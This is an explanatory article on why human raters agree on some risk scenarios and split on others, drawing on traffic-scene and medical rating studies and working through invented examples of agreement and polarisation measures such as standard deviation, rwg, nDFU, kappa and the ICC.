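# Disagreement in Human Risk Judgements: Why Raters Agree on Some Scenarios and Split on Others

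## What is a risk rating, and when do two raters disagree?

A risk rating is a judgement of how dangerous something is, given as a number or a category such as "safe" or "unsafe". Organisations that need such judgements usually ask several people about the same case, and the answers often differ, much more on some cases than on others. Nearly everybody would give a photograph of a straight, empty road in daylight a 0 or a 1 out of 10. But if the photograph shows a cyclist riding past a parked lorry, one viewer might see plenty of room and give it a 2, while another thinks of the lorry's door swinging open and gives it an 8.

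Developers of automated vehicles want these ratings because a car that never hits anything can still frighten the people inside it. In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023) suggest that a car able to predict how risky a scene feels could slow down in time. It could also determine whether it is safe to hand control back to the driver. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 141,628 ratings of short motorway clips from 2,164 people. Outside traffic, triage nurses rate how urgently each patient needs a doctor, content moderators rate posts by the harm they might do, and AI safety testers rate chatbots' answers. These ratings have consequences, such as a patient waiting or a post being removed, so somebody has to decide what to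 do when the raters differ.

A scenario is the image, video clip, conversation or written case description that people rate. A rater is a person who rates it, and an AI rater is an AI system that does the same job. The scale is the set of answers a rater can choose from, and it varies between studies. For their dashcam photographs, de Winter and colleagues asked "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation", and raters answered on a slider from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025), 20 drivers watched traffic videos while holding down one of five keys, for no risk, almost no risk, slight risk, risk and high risk. Instructions also affect ratings. He and colleagues told their raters to judge the most dangerous moment in each clip, so a clip with one sudden scare can get the same rating as a clip with a long uneasy stretch.

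A reference standard is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they test something else against it. For medical tests, the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* defines it as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method that is free of error. With risk ratings, the best available method is often just more ratings. In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues tested how well an early image-reading model from OpenAI could predict the risk that humans see in 210 traffic images. Their reference standard was the existing ratings of each image by roughly 650 people.

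### How likely, and how bad

Most official definitions of risk have two parts. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Xu, Reniers and Yang (2024), in *A Multidisciplinary Review into the Evolution of Risk Concepts*, treat the same two elements as indispensable in engineering. They also discuss an influential version from Kaplan and Garrick, who treated risk as a list of possible scenarios, each with a likelihood *l* and a consequence *x*. For the cyclist and the lorry, the list might include "nothing happens", "the door opens and the cyclist brakes", and "the cyclist swerves under a car", which is very unlikely but has a terrible consequence.

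A rater has to squeeze the whole list into one number, and a question like "how risky is this?" gives no hint how. One common method is to multiply each likelihood by its consequence and add up the results:

expected harm = *l*₁*x*₁ + *l*₂*x*₂ + …

Under this rule, a 1-in-2 chance of a harm of size 2 equals a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of size 1,000, since both come to 1. But one rater might find the rare catastrophe much riskier, while another might find it safer because it will almost certainly not happen. They can accept every figure in the list and still give different ratings. Some disciplines do not start from the list. According to Xu and colleagues, finance tends to measure risk by how widely returns vary around their average. Anthropologists in the "cultural theory" tradition hold that what counts as a risk depends on the society.

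People seem to weigh different factors depending on the task. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), online participants watched real clips of minor mishaps and judged how risky each scene was, how possible an accident was and how dangerous it would be. Their riskiness ratings followed how dangerous they thought an accident would be (a standardised regression weight of 0.77) far more closely than how possible they thought one was (0.30).

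Train drivers, by contrast, said little about consequences. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) interviewed 33 drivers about 15 still images of possible collisions, and only 3.4 per cent of the 11,741 coded statements were about consequences. Those statements came up mostly when the obstacle was an object or an animal. Drivers may have seen no need to discuss consequences when a person was on the track, because a train that hits someone usually kills them. The two results do not strictly conflict, since how often drivers mention consequences does not measure how much weight they give them. But the results do suggest that one rater can treat "how risky is this?" mainly as a question about harm, while another treats it mainly as a question about chance.

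### Perceived risk and objective risk

Raters can also answer the same question with a feeling instead of a calculation. In *Tell me how you feel*, Kinnear (2013) distinguishes three concepts. Objective risk is the rate of unwanted outcomes relative to exposure, such as crashes per million vehicles through a bend. A subjective risk estimate is a driver's own judgement of the objective probability. The feeling of risk is the sensation and emotional response that the situation triggers. In rating studies, "perceived risk" usually means something closer to the feeling, but a slider from "no risk" to "extreme risk" doesn't specify whether to rate the feeling or the estimate.

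Kinnear describes an experiment by Fuller and colleagues in which drivers watched film of the same roads, digitally altered to show different speeds. Ratings of task difficulty and felt risk rose together as speed increased, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. But the drivers' estimates of the probability of a crash stayed low at first and rose only at higher speeds. So at a moderate speed, the same driver could honestly give a middling rating for how risky the drive feels and a near-zero estimate for how likely a crash is.

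People's feelings about a risk and their estimates of it sometimes rise and fall together. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, showed each of 340 people one of four videos of robots. Answers to questions about nerves and stress correlated at 0.81 with answers to questions about physical injury, including its likelihood and severity. The videos differed in nearly everything, from a robot touching a girl's cheeks to a robotic arm launching a passenger out of a chair, whereas Fuller and colleagues changed only the speed.

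Objective risk is also hard to measure, because crashes are rare at any one spot. Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2013), in *Reading the Risk of New Zealand Roads*, define it as a likelihood calculated from past crashes, but for their main comparison they used road protection scores from a road assessment programme. In a simulator, 69 people watched video of rural roads and rated the risk with a meter on the steering wheel. Their ratings mostly matched the scores, but they over-rated curves and narrow lanes and under-rated intersections, narrow shoulders, ditches and power poles. Ten other viewers, whose eye movements were tracked, did not fixate on the under-rated roadside hazards. When 14 people drove the actual roads and later explained their ratings, none of them mentioned a ditch or a pole, so raters can agree with one another because they all overlook the same hazard.

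Perceived risk can also change objective risk. Charlton and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Watts and Quimby, in which 60 drivers rated the risk along a 16-mile rural route. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with objective risk, and the five places rated riskiest had no crash history. Watts and Quimby guessed that drivers are more careful in places that frighten them, which prevents crashes.

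In the photographs that de Winter and colleagues used, the faster the camera car had been going, the lower people rated the risk (a correlation of −0.63), although going faster on any given stretch of road is more dangerous. This is probably partly because people drive fast where the road looks safe. It is also because the viewers could not see the speed. The photograph with the highest average rating showed a car approaching from the front, and it would probably have looked much less risky to anyone who knew that the camera car was almost standing still.

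### Level, order and category

The ratings below are invented. Six raters, R1 to R6, score the same five traffic scenes from 0 to 10.

| Scenario | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Empty road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B. Child running into the road | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| C. Dense slow traffic | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| D. Pedestrian at the kerb | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |
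| E. Cyclist passing a parked lorry | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 5.0 |

R1 and R2 disagree slightly about level. R2 is a bit stricter, rating each scene the same as R1 or one point higher, but both put the five scenes in the same order.

R3 and R4 disagree about the order of the scenes. Their averages over the five scenes are less than a point apart (4.8 and 5.6), so neither is much stricter than the other. But among C, D and E, R3 rates the dense traffic riskiest and the cyclist least risky, while R4 ranks the three in the reverse order, so no adjustment for strictness would make their ratings agree.

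Disagreement about category arises when ratings are turned into decisions. Suppose that 6 or more means "unsafe". Then R3 and R6 call the dense traffic unsafe and the other four call it safe, although no two of the six are more than a point apart. R4 and R6 are three points apart on the pedestrian, but both call it unsafe. Raters who answer only "safe" or "unsafe" also apply their own cut-off, the level of risk at which they start to call a scenario unsafe. Two people who would both rate a scenario 6 will label it differently if one has a cut-off of 5 and the other 7.

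Real ratings show all of this, usually mixed together. In the study by de Winter and colleagues, which had 1,378 participants, the average rating on a 0 to 100 version of the scale was 37.8 among Americans and 24.2 among Ukrainians. Despite this large gap in level, the order of the photographs hardly changed. The American averages correlated at 0.82 with those of Ukrainians and Russians together, compared with about 0.86 expected for two random groups of the same sizes. But a single participant's ratings correlated with the crowd's averages at only 0.41 on average, and for roughly one participant in twenty the correlation was negative. Some of that must be real difference in outlook and some of it haste, since participants were paid 25 US cents to rate 100 photographs.

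*Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026) describes an experiment that reduced five-point ratings of street images to three categories: low, neutral and high. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.37 for how safe a street looked, 0.50 for how wealthy it looked and 0.17 for how boring it looked.

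Scenes C, D and E have nearly the same mean in the last column of the table, but their ratings are distributed differently. In C, six people share a moderate concern. In D, their ratings are scattered over most of the scale, from 2 to 9. In E, they split into two groups with nobody between 2 and 8, so no one gave the average rating of 5.

Published averages are uncertain in the same way. The train drivers Müller and Schmidt interviewed rated a construction site with workers beside the track 5.1 out of 10 on average, and a group of people behind trees 4.9. Either figure would fit a C, a D or an E. Müller and Schmidt used the ratings only for a rough comparison of the images, because a still picture does not show how fast the train is going, and a driver could give any rating from 1 to 10 depending on the speed they assumed.

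## How is disagreement measured?

The mean rating alone cannot distinguish scene C of the invented table, where raters share a moderate concern, from scene E, where they split. Measures of spread can, because they give each scenario a number for how far apart its ratings lie. Measures of agreement and reliability give one number for a whole set of scenarios. Studies often report only that number, which can be very high even when some scenarios in the set divide the raters in half.

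### One scenario at a time

The standard deviation is the most familiar measure of spread. For *n* ratings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

standard deviation = √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − mean)² ÷ (*n* − 1) ]

In scene D, the six ratings lie 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5 points from the mean. The squares of those distances add up to 37.5. Dividing by 5 gives a variance of 7.5, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 2.74. The standard deviation is 3.69 for scene E and about half a point for each of the other three scenes.

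Because of the squaring, one odd answer can greatly increase the standard deviation. Suppose R6 misreads the slider and gives the child running into the road a 0 instead of a 10. The standard deviation of B jumps from 0.52 to 3.95, which is higher than E's, although five of the six people still agree almost perfectly. The interquartile range, the distance between the ratings a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, is much less sensitive to a single odd answer. It is 1 for B with or without R6's mistake, 5 for D and 6 for E.

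Where raters give labels instead of numbers, the simplest measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of all pairs of raters who label a scenario differently. If *s* people say "safe" and *u* say "unsafe":

pairwise disagreement = (*s* × *u*) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2]

If ratings of 6 or more again count as "unsafe", the dense traffic in C gets four safe labels and two unsafe ones, so 8 of the 15 pairs of raters disagree (0.53). D and E each get three safe and three unsafe labels, so 9 of the 15 pairs disagree (0.60), the maximum for six raters. C looks almost as contested as E because the labels don't record how far apart the ratings are.

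Entropy measures how hard it is to guess a randomly chosen rater's answer. If *p* is the share of raters who chose each answer:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit when answers are split evenly between two options. On the original 0 to 10 ratings, D scores 2.58 because all six answers are different, and E scores 1.92 because two people gave a 2 and two gave an 8. E has the higher standard deviation, however. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are, so the empty road, with three 0s and three 1s, scores 1.00 and would score the same with three 0s and three 10s.

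The within-group agreement index, *r*_wg, compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random answers would have. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the usual formula, in which *S*² is the observed variance and *K* is the number of points on the scale:

*r*_wg = 1 − *S*² ÷ [(*K*² − 1) ÷ 12]

The part in square brackets is the variance if every answer were equally likely. For a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 points, this variance is 10. That gives 1 − 7.5/10 = 0.25 for D and 1 − 13.6/10 = −0.36 for E. The negative value means that the raters of E differ more than they would if they had picked their numbers at random.

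Statisticians have disagreed about how to treat negative values of *r*_wg. According to O'Neill, the inventors of the index attributed them to sampling error and recommended resetting them to 0. Lindell and colleagues kept them because they can indicate clusters of raters near both ends of the scale. Resetting E's value would discard this evidence of two camps. However, a single rater's mistake can also produce a negative value, as R6's slip on the slider would for B (*r*_wg = −0.56). Two camps can also produce a positive value if they are close enough together. Three people at 3 and three at 7 would give an *r*_wg of 0.52, which is higher than the value for D's scattered ratings.

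The usual cutoff for agreement on *r*_wg is 0.70, which O'Neill traces to little more than a phone call. How strict that cutoff is depends on the version of the index. One version divides by the largest variance the scale allows (25 for a scale from 0 to 10) instead of the variance of random answers. D, whose ratings run from 2 to 9, scores exactly 0.70 on that version and so would pass as agreement. Another version, *a*_wg, uses the largest variance possible at the scenario's own mean, because ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary.

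### Scatter or two camps

By every measure so far except entropy on the full ratings, E shows at least as much disagreement as D. But for the standard deviation, the interquartile range and *r*_wg, this is only because E's ratings are more spread out. If E's two camps were at 3 and 7, its standard deviation would be 2.19 and it would seem to show less disagreement than D. To distinguish scattered ratings from opposing camps, a measure has to account for the shape of the distribution.

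One such measure is the normalised distance from unimodality, or nDFU. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, apply it to ratings of toxic comments and of chatbots' answers. Start at the tallest bar of the histogram and move outwards in each direction. If the ratings have a single peak, the bars never get taller along the way. If they do get taller, take the largest rise from one bar to the next:

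nDFU = largest rise ÷ height of the tallest bar

The result is 0 for a single peak. It is 1 when a second peak is as tall as the main one and the bar just before it is empty.

With only six ratings on an 11-point scale, nearly every gap counts as a valley, and D would score 1, the same as E. The ratings therefore need to be grouped first. In five bands (0–1, 2–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10), D has 0, 2, 2, 1 and 1 ratings and scores 0, while E has 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 and scores 1. B, with R6's slip, would score just 0.2, which is about right for one stray answer. Other bands could give different scores, and the solution is to use more raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that tracing polarisation to particular groups of raters typically takes no more than 20 raters per comment, but many text datasets have three to five.

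A weakness of nDFU, as Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Polarization*, is that it ignores how far apart the peaks are. On a five-point scale, a group split between 1 and 3 scores the same as a group split between 1 and 5.

Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, built distance in. They showed 15 histograms of opinions on a five-point scale to researchers who study polarisation, asked how polarised each one was from 0 to 100, and fitted a formula to the answers of 58 of them. With *n*₁ to *n*₅ as the number of people at each point and *n* as the total:

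*P* = [2.14 *n*₂*n*₄ + 2.70(*n*₁*n*₄ + *n*₂*n*₅) + 3.96 *n*₁*n*₅] ÷ (0.0099 *n*²)

Each product counts the pairs of people on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the pairs furthest apart get the most weight. With the same five bands, D scores 27 and E scores 65.

The standard deviation of six ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can be at most 5.48. D has 50 per cent of that maximum and E has 67 per cent. The standard deviation and *P* therefore give roughly similar results for E, but D looks far more divided by standard deviation than by *P*. Koudenburg and colleagues found the same pattern in their histograms. Compared with the experts' judgements, the standard deviation overstated polarisation at low and moderate values but was close at high values. Its typical error was 28 points out of 100, against 8 for *P*, although *P* had the advantage of being fitted to those histograms. In practice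 the two measures often move together, and they correlated at about 0.88 across three studies in *A Polarized Discourse* in which people guessed how opinions were distributed among Australians.

However, *P* is probably not suited to risk ratings. The midpoint of an opinion scale is a neutral point between disagreement and agreement, while the midpoint of a risk scale is just moderate risk. If half the raters see no risk in a scene and the other half see moderate risk, most people would call that a split, but *P* would be 0 because nobody is past the midpoint.

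| Measure | A. Empty road | B. Child | C. Slow traffic | D. Pedestrian | E. Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.74 | 3.69 |
| Interquartile range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Pairwise disagreement (safe/unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the 0–10 ratings (bits) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.58 | 1.92 |
| *r*_wg | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.36 |
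| nDFU (five bands) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *P* (five bands) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 65 |

The bimodality coefficient, another measure of polarisation, does badly on the same scenes. It is (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. A value above about 0.55, the value for an even spread of answers, is supposed to suggest more than one peak. E gets 0.92 and D 0.62, but A, B and C all get the maximum of 1.00, because each contains exactly two different numbers and the coefficient doesn't account for how close they are. In simulations, Di Martino and colleagues found that it also classed a distribution with one peak and a long slope as strongly bimodal, which matters for risk ratings because they often pile up at the safe end.

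Van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement runs from −1 (two equal camps at opposite ends) through 0 (an even spread) to +1 (everyone in one category). It has the opposite fault. Di Martino and colleagues found it so sensitive to the distance between peaks that it could fail to detect a visibly two-peaked distribution. In the five bands above, E scores −0.04, almost the same as an even spread.

None of these measures is enough by itself. The standard deviation gives the width of the disagreement and nDFU gives its shape, so together they describe most cases fairly well. With only a handful of raters, printing the ratings themselves is better.

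### A whole set of scenarios

Percent agreement is the share of pairs of raters who give the same label, averaged over all the scenarios. Among the six invented raters, all pairs agree on A and B, 47 per cent agree on C, and 40 per cent agree on each of D and E. The average is 65 per cent.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

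Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each labelled scenes at random but kept their usual rate of each label. R3 calls two of the five scenes unsafe and R4 calls three unsafe, so their chance agreement is (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.48. They agree on only two of the five scenes, the empty road and the child, so their observed agreement is 0.40. Kappa is therefore (0.40 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48) = −0.15, slightly worse than chance.

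Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters and calculates chance agreement from everyone's labels combined. Of the 30 labels, 14 are "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30.

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings, and it lets researchers choose what counts as disagreement. If every mismatch between safe and unsafe labels counts equally, alpha for the five scenes is 0.33. If disagreement is the squared distance between the original numbers, alpha is 0.65, because a one-point difference between raters is very small compared with the difference between ratings of the empty road and the child. Agreement for the same six people and five scenes can therefore range from 0.30 to 0.65 depending on how it is calculated, and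 readers may not notice which method was used.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between scenarios:

ICC for one rater = variance between scenarios ÷ (variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios)

For the five scenes, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.69 for a single rater. It is 0.93 for the average of all six raters, which is higher because individual differences partly cancel out when ratings are averaged. Some versions of the ICC count it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another, while others only measure whether raters put the scenarios in the same order with similar gaps. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports which version it used and for how many raters.

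In *Comparability of Self-Ratings and Observer Ratings in Occupational Psychosocial Risk Assessments*, Schneider, Mädler and Lang (2019) asked 598 German workers in 22 kinds of job to rate how often certain conditions occurred in their work, on a four-point scale. The ICC averaged 0.15 for one worker and 0.77 for the average of a group, which typically had about 27 workers. These figures support their conclusion that group averages are reliable but a single worker's ratings are not. Their conclusion that the workers were "interchangeable" is harder to accept, because 85 per cent of the variance lay between people doing the same job. The average *r*_wg was 0.42, meaning that ratings within a group varied on average 58 per cent as much as random answers would. They called this good agreement because simulated groups answering at random rarely scored above 0.28, but agreeing more than chance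 is a weak standard for good agreement.

A single figure for a whole set of scenarios doesn't show which ones split the raters. The 65 per cent agreement in the invented table comes from two scenes with full agreement and three with very little. Five scenes with one dissenter each would give 67 per cent, so the summary figure couldn't distinguish the two sets. The ICC has the same problem because it relies on the average variance within scenarios. For the five scenes in the table, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.1, but each scene's own standard deviation is either about 0.5 or above 2.7. Indices like *r*_wg give each rated item its own value, which O'Neill considers an advantage because researchers can then find the cases with unusually high or low agreement.

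### When nearly everything is safe

Suppose two people label 100 clips. They agree that 48 are safe and 48 are unsafe, and they disagree about 4. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.92. Kappa can be low even when raters agree this often if almost all the clips get the same label, because chance agreement is then much higher.

Now suppose they label 100 clips of ordinary driving. They agree that 95 are safe and that 1 is unsafe, and each of them also flags 2 clips that the other calls safe. They still disagree about 4 clips in 100. But each calls 97 per cent of the clips safe, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 94.2 per cent of the time. Kappa falls to (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942) = 0.31.

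Critics have long faulted kappa and similar measures for this sensitivity to lopsided data, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos list it alongside doubts about whether correcting for chance makes sense at all. But the low value is still informative, because at least one of the two people flagged 5 of the ordinary clips and both flagged only 1 of them. If the purpose of the labels is to find the dangerous clips, 0.31 is a better guide than 96 per cent. It makes sense to report agreement on safe and unsafe labels separately. When one person calls an ordinary clip safe, the other agrees 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to 33 per cent when one calls it unsafe.

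The rarity of hazards can also change the labels people give. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which people watched a third of a second of road video and decided whether it showed a hazard. Other drivers had already rated the clips from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous). In the experiment with feedback after every answer, hazards made up half of the clips in one session and 4 per cent in another. When hazards were rare, a clip's rating had to be 0.30 higher before people were as likely as not to call it a hazard. So a kappa from a balanced test set may be a poor guide to how well the same raters would agree on normal traffic, because both the kappa arithmetic and the raters' cut-offs would be different.

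### When all scenarios carry similar risk

The ICC has a similar weakness. Its formula includes the variance between scenarios, so the ICC can change even when raters disagree about each scenario just as much as before. Suppose the ratings of each scenario have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scenarios' average ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the ICC for one rater is 9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 4) = 0.06.

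In the invented table, removing the empty road and the child lowers the ICC for one rater from 0.69 to −0.19, even though the other ratings are unchanged. (Researchers usually treat a negative estimate as zero.) The three remaining scenes have nearly the same mean rating, so little of the remaining variation comes from differences between scenes.

The same data can therefore give a high *r*_wg and a low ICC. In *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, people answered questions about the culture and resources of their own clinics. Agreement within clinics, calculated in the usual way, was good on all seven scales, with *r*_wg between 0.73 and 0.91. But differences between clinics accounted for only 10 to 22 per cent of the variance on six of the scales, and the ICC was negative on the seventh. One plausible explanation is that colleagues broadly agreed and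 the clinics were much alike. However, part of the high *r*_wg comes from combining several questions into each scale. O'Neill shows that when *r*_wg is 0.25 on each of ten questions, it is 0.77 for the scale that combines them.

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) describes a group of raters together with a set of scenarios. A low ICC may mean that the raters disagree strongly, or that the scenarios are very similar, such as 200 photographs of much the same road.

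### A precise average without a consensus

Average ratings can be very reliable even when individuals agree much less. In the dashcam study by de Winter and colleagues, each participant rated a random 100 of the 210 photographs. The researchers split the participants into two halves of 689 and calculated each photograph's average rating in each half, from about 326 ratings. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.98, while the average correlation between one participant and the crowd was 0.41.

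The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two figures. If *r*₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is:

*r*ₖ = *k r*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁]

Reliability rises with *k* even if the raters never agree any better, because their individual quirks cancel out. Turning the formula round gives the reliability of one rater from that of the average:

*r*₁ = *r*ₖ ÷ [*k* − (*k* − 1) *r*ₖ] = 0.98 ÷ (326 − 325 × 0.98) = 0.98 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.13

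So only about 13 per cent of the variance in individual ratings comes from differences between the photographs. One person's ratings should correlate with the average ratings of a very large crowd at the square root of *r*₁, which is 0.36. Because 0.98 is rounded, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.41.

The observed 0.41 is at the top of that range, probably because the formula counts differences in raters' strictness as error. Different people rated different photographs, so a photograph that happened to get many strict raters had a slightly inflated average. But a person's own strictness doesn't affect their correlation with the crowd, because adding 10 points to all of their ratings leaves the correlation unchanged.

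Individuals also varied widely in how well they matched the crowd. The middle half of participants had correlations with the crowd between 0.29 and 0.57, and the 99th percentile was only 0.75.

The same numbers give a rough idea of how much people disagreed about a typical photograph. On the 0 to 100 version of the scale, the photographs' average ratings had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If differences between photographs account for 13 per cent of the total variance, ratings of the same photograph must have had a standard deviation of about 21 points (between 18 and 23, given the rounding), more than twice the standard deviation of the averages.

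An average can therefore be precise even when raters disagree. If 650 raters split like those in scene E, with half near 2 and half near 8, their mean would be 5, with a standard error of only 0.14. A second group of 650 would almost certainly produce nearly the same mean, even though nobody gave a rating of 5.

Average ratings from small panels can be unreliable. De Winter and colleagues criticise earlier traffic studies for relying on between 8 and 14 raters. With a single-rater reliability of 0.13, the average of 10 people would have a reliability of 0.60, and it would take 27 people to reach 0.80. Those studies used other material and perhaps more careful raters, so their averages may well be more reliable than this, but researchers have to check the reliability in each study.

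The ratings in *Road Hazard Stimuli* (2023) look like the opposite case. Its 48 observers rated 1,356 brief clips. The ratings covered the entire scale, and the abstract describes the agreement between observers as high. According to Song and Wolfe, the observers were licensed drivers aged 20 to 35, and each rated every clip, in two sessions of about 45 minutes. The clips came from videos posted on social media, and roughly a third showed a hazard that required an immediate response.

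These drivers may have agreed better than the 1,378 people who rated photographs, since the drivers saw moving traffic and could judge speed. But the choice of scenes could produce much of the contrast on its own. The photographs came from ordinary drives around Karlsruhe, and most of their averages fell between about 24 and 41 out of 100. If the averages had covered the scale evenly from 0 to 100, and people had still differed by 21 points about each scene, the ICC for one rater would have been about 0.66 instead of 0.13.

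To tell whether people agree more about some scenes than others, researchers need the spread of ratings for each scene. De Winter and colleagues report only averages for their 210 photographs, but they published the raw ratings in *Supplementary data for the paper 'Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes'* (2023). About 650 people rated each photograph, so anyone can use the data to calculate a standard deviation and an nDFU for each one.

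## Do raters agree at the extremes and split in the middle?

In the invented table, the six raters nearly agree about the empty road and the child but split on two of the three scenes in between. Many people would expect the same pattern in real ratings, but few studies cover the whole range from harmless to severe and also report how much raters agreed at each level. Most of these studies come from medicine, and their raters judged a diagnosis, a treatment or the quality of an answer rather than risk itself.

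### Traffic scenes

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did ask people about risk itself in *RISEE*, a driving study. They filmed a slip road on the Shanghai–Chongqing motorway from a drone, picked out 179 moments in which vehicles had to react to one another, and rebuilt each as a 15- to 20-second video from the driver's point of view. In a driving simulator, 101 people rated the videos on a five-point scale from "minimal risk" to "extremely high risk", which gave about 20 usable ratings per scene.

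For most scenes, the standard deviation was between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Random answers on a five-point scale would have a standard deviation of 1.41, so these scenes have an *r*_wg between 0.82 and 0.28. Only two scenes had a standard deviation of 0. In one, the viewer's car drives at a constant speed with another car following it. In the other, which every viewer rated "extremely high risk", the viewer's car pulls out of the slip road and almost hits a car on the motorway. It then swerves back to overtake a second car, nearly hits that one too, and squeezes in just before the lane runs out.

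At the other end of the range, the ratings for one scene had a standard deviation of 1.34, close to what random ratings would produce. The car joins the motorway and crosses straight to the far left lane. It keeps a safe distance from the other vehicles but ends up very near the guardrail, and changing several lanes in a row is illegal in China. Some viewers rated the scene low risk and others rated it high risk.

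This looks like the expected pattern, but the experiment may have caused the perfect agreement on the two unanimous scenes. Before the ratings began, Wu and colleagues showed everyone one typical safe scene and one typical critical scene to mark the ends of the scale, which left 177 others. They don't say whether these are the two unanimous scenes, but it seems likely, since each pair has one safe scene and one dangerous one. If so, the viewers were mostly repeating what the researchers had just told them.

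The evidence for agreement is better at the dangerous end. Wu and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort the viewers into four groups by how much they worry about traffic risks. The two least worried groups mostly used the lowest three points of the scale, but all four groups rated certain scenes as high risk. The researchers did not compare each scene's standard deviation with its mean rating, so it is unclear whether people disagreed most about the scenes with moderate ratings.

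Ratings of dashcam photographs fit this pattern. De Winter and colleagues found that the gap between American raters and those from Ukraine and Russia did not extend to the higher-risk photographs. The national groups therefore seem to have differed more about lower-risk scenes than higher-risk ones, which supports only half of the popular expectation that raters agree at both extremes. These results are group averages for photographs from ordinary drives, so they don't show how much individuals differed or how raters would judge near-crashes.

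### Patients and biopsies

Medical studies often cover a wider range of severity. Acromegaly is a rare disease in which a tumour, almost always in the pituitary gland, causes the body to make too much growth hormone. In *Development of ACRODAT®, a new software medical device* (2017), van der Lely, Gomez and colleagues asked 21 specialists from six countries to judge invented patients, in order to build a tool for monitoring the disease. Each patient was described by five measurements: the level of the hormone IGF-I, the state of the tumour, related illnesses, symptoms, and quality of life. Each measurement had three levels, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The specialists classed each patient as stable, as having mild disease activity, or as having significant disease activity that required action. They were judging how severe the disease is now, which is related to risk but not the same.

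Nearly all the specialists judged 52 patients each, including ten whom everyone judged. The table shows the votes on those ten, with the five levels in the order above.

| Levels of the five measurements | Stable | Mild | Significant | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0.53 |
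| 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 3, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 0.40 |
| 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.43 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 0.66 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 1.00 |

The specialists agreed completely at both extremes and less everywhere else. They disagreed most when some measurements looked bad and others looked fine. Agreement was lowest, at 0.40, for a patient with a very high hormone level, moderate symptoms and nothing else wrong. It was next lowest for a patient whose tumour had grown but whose hormone level was normal. The specialists agreed more about the patient who was moderately ill in every respect, whom 17 of the 21 called mild.

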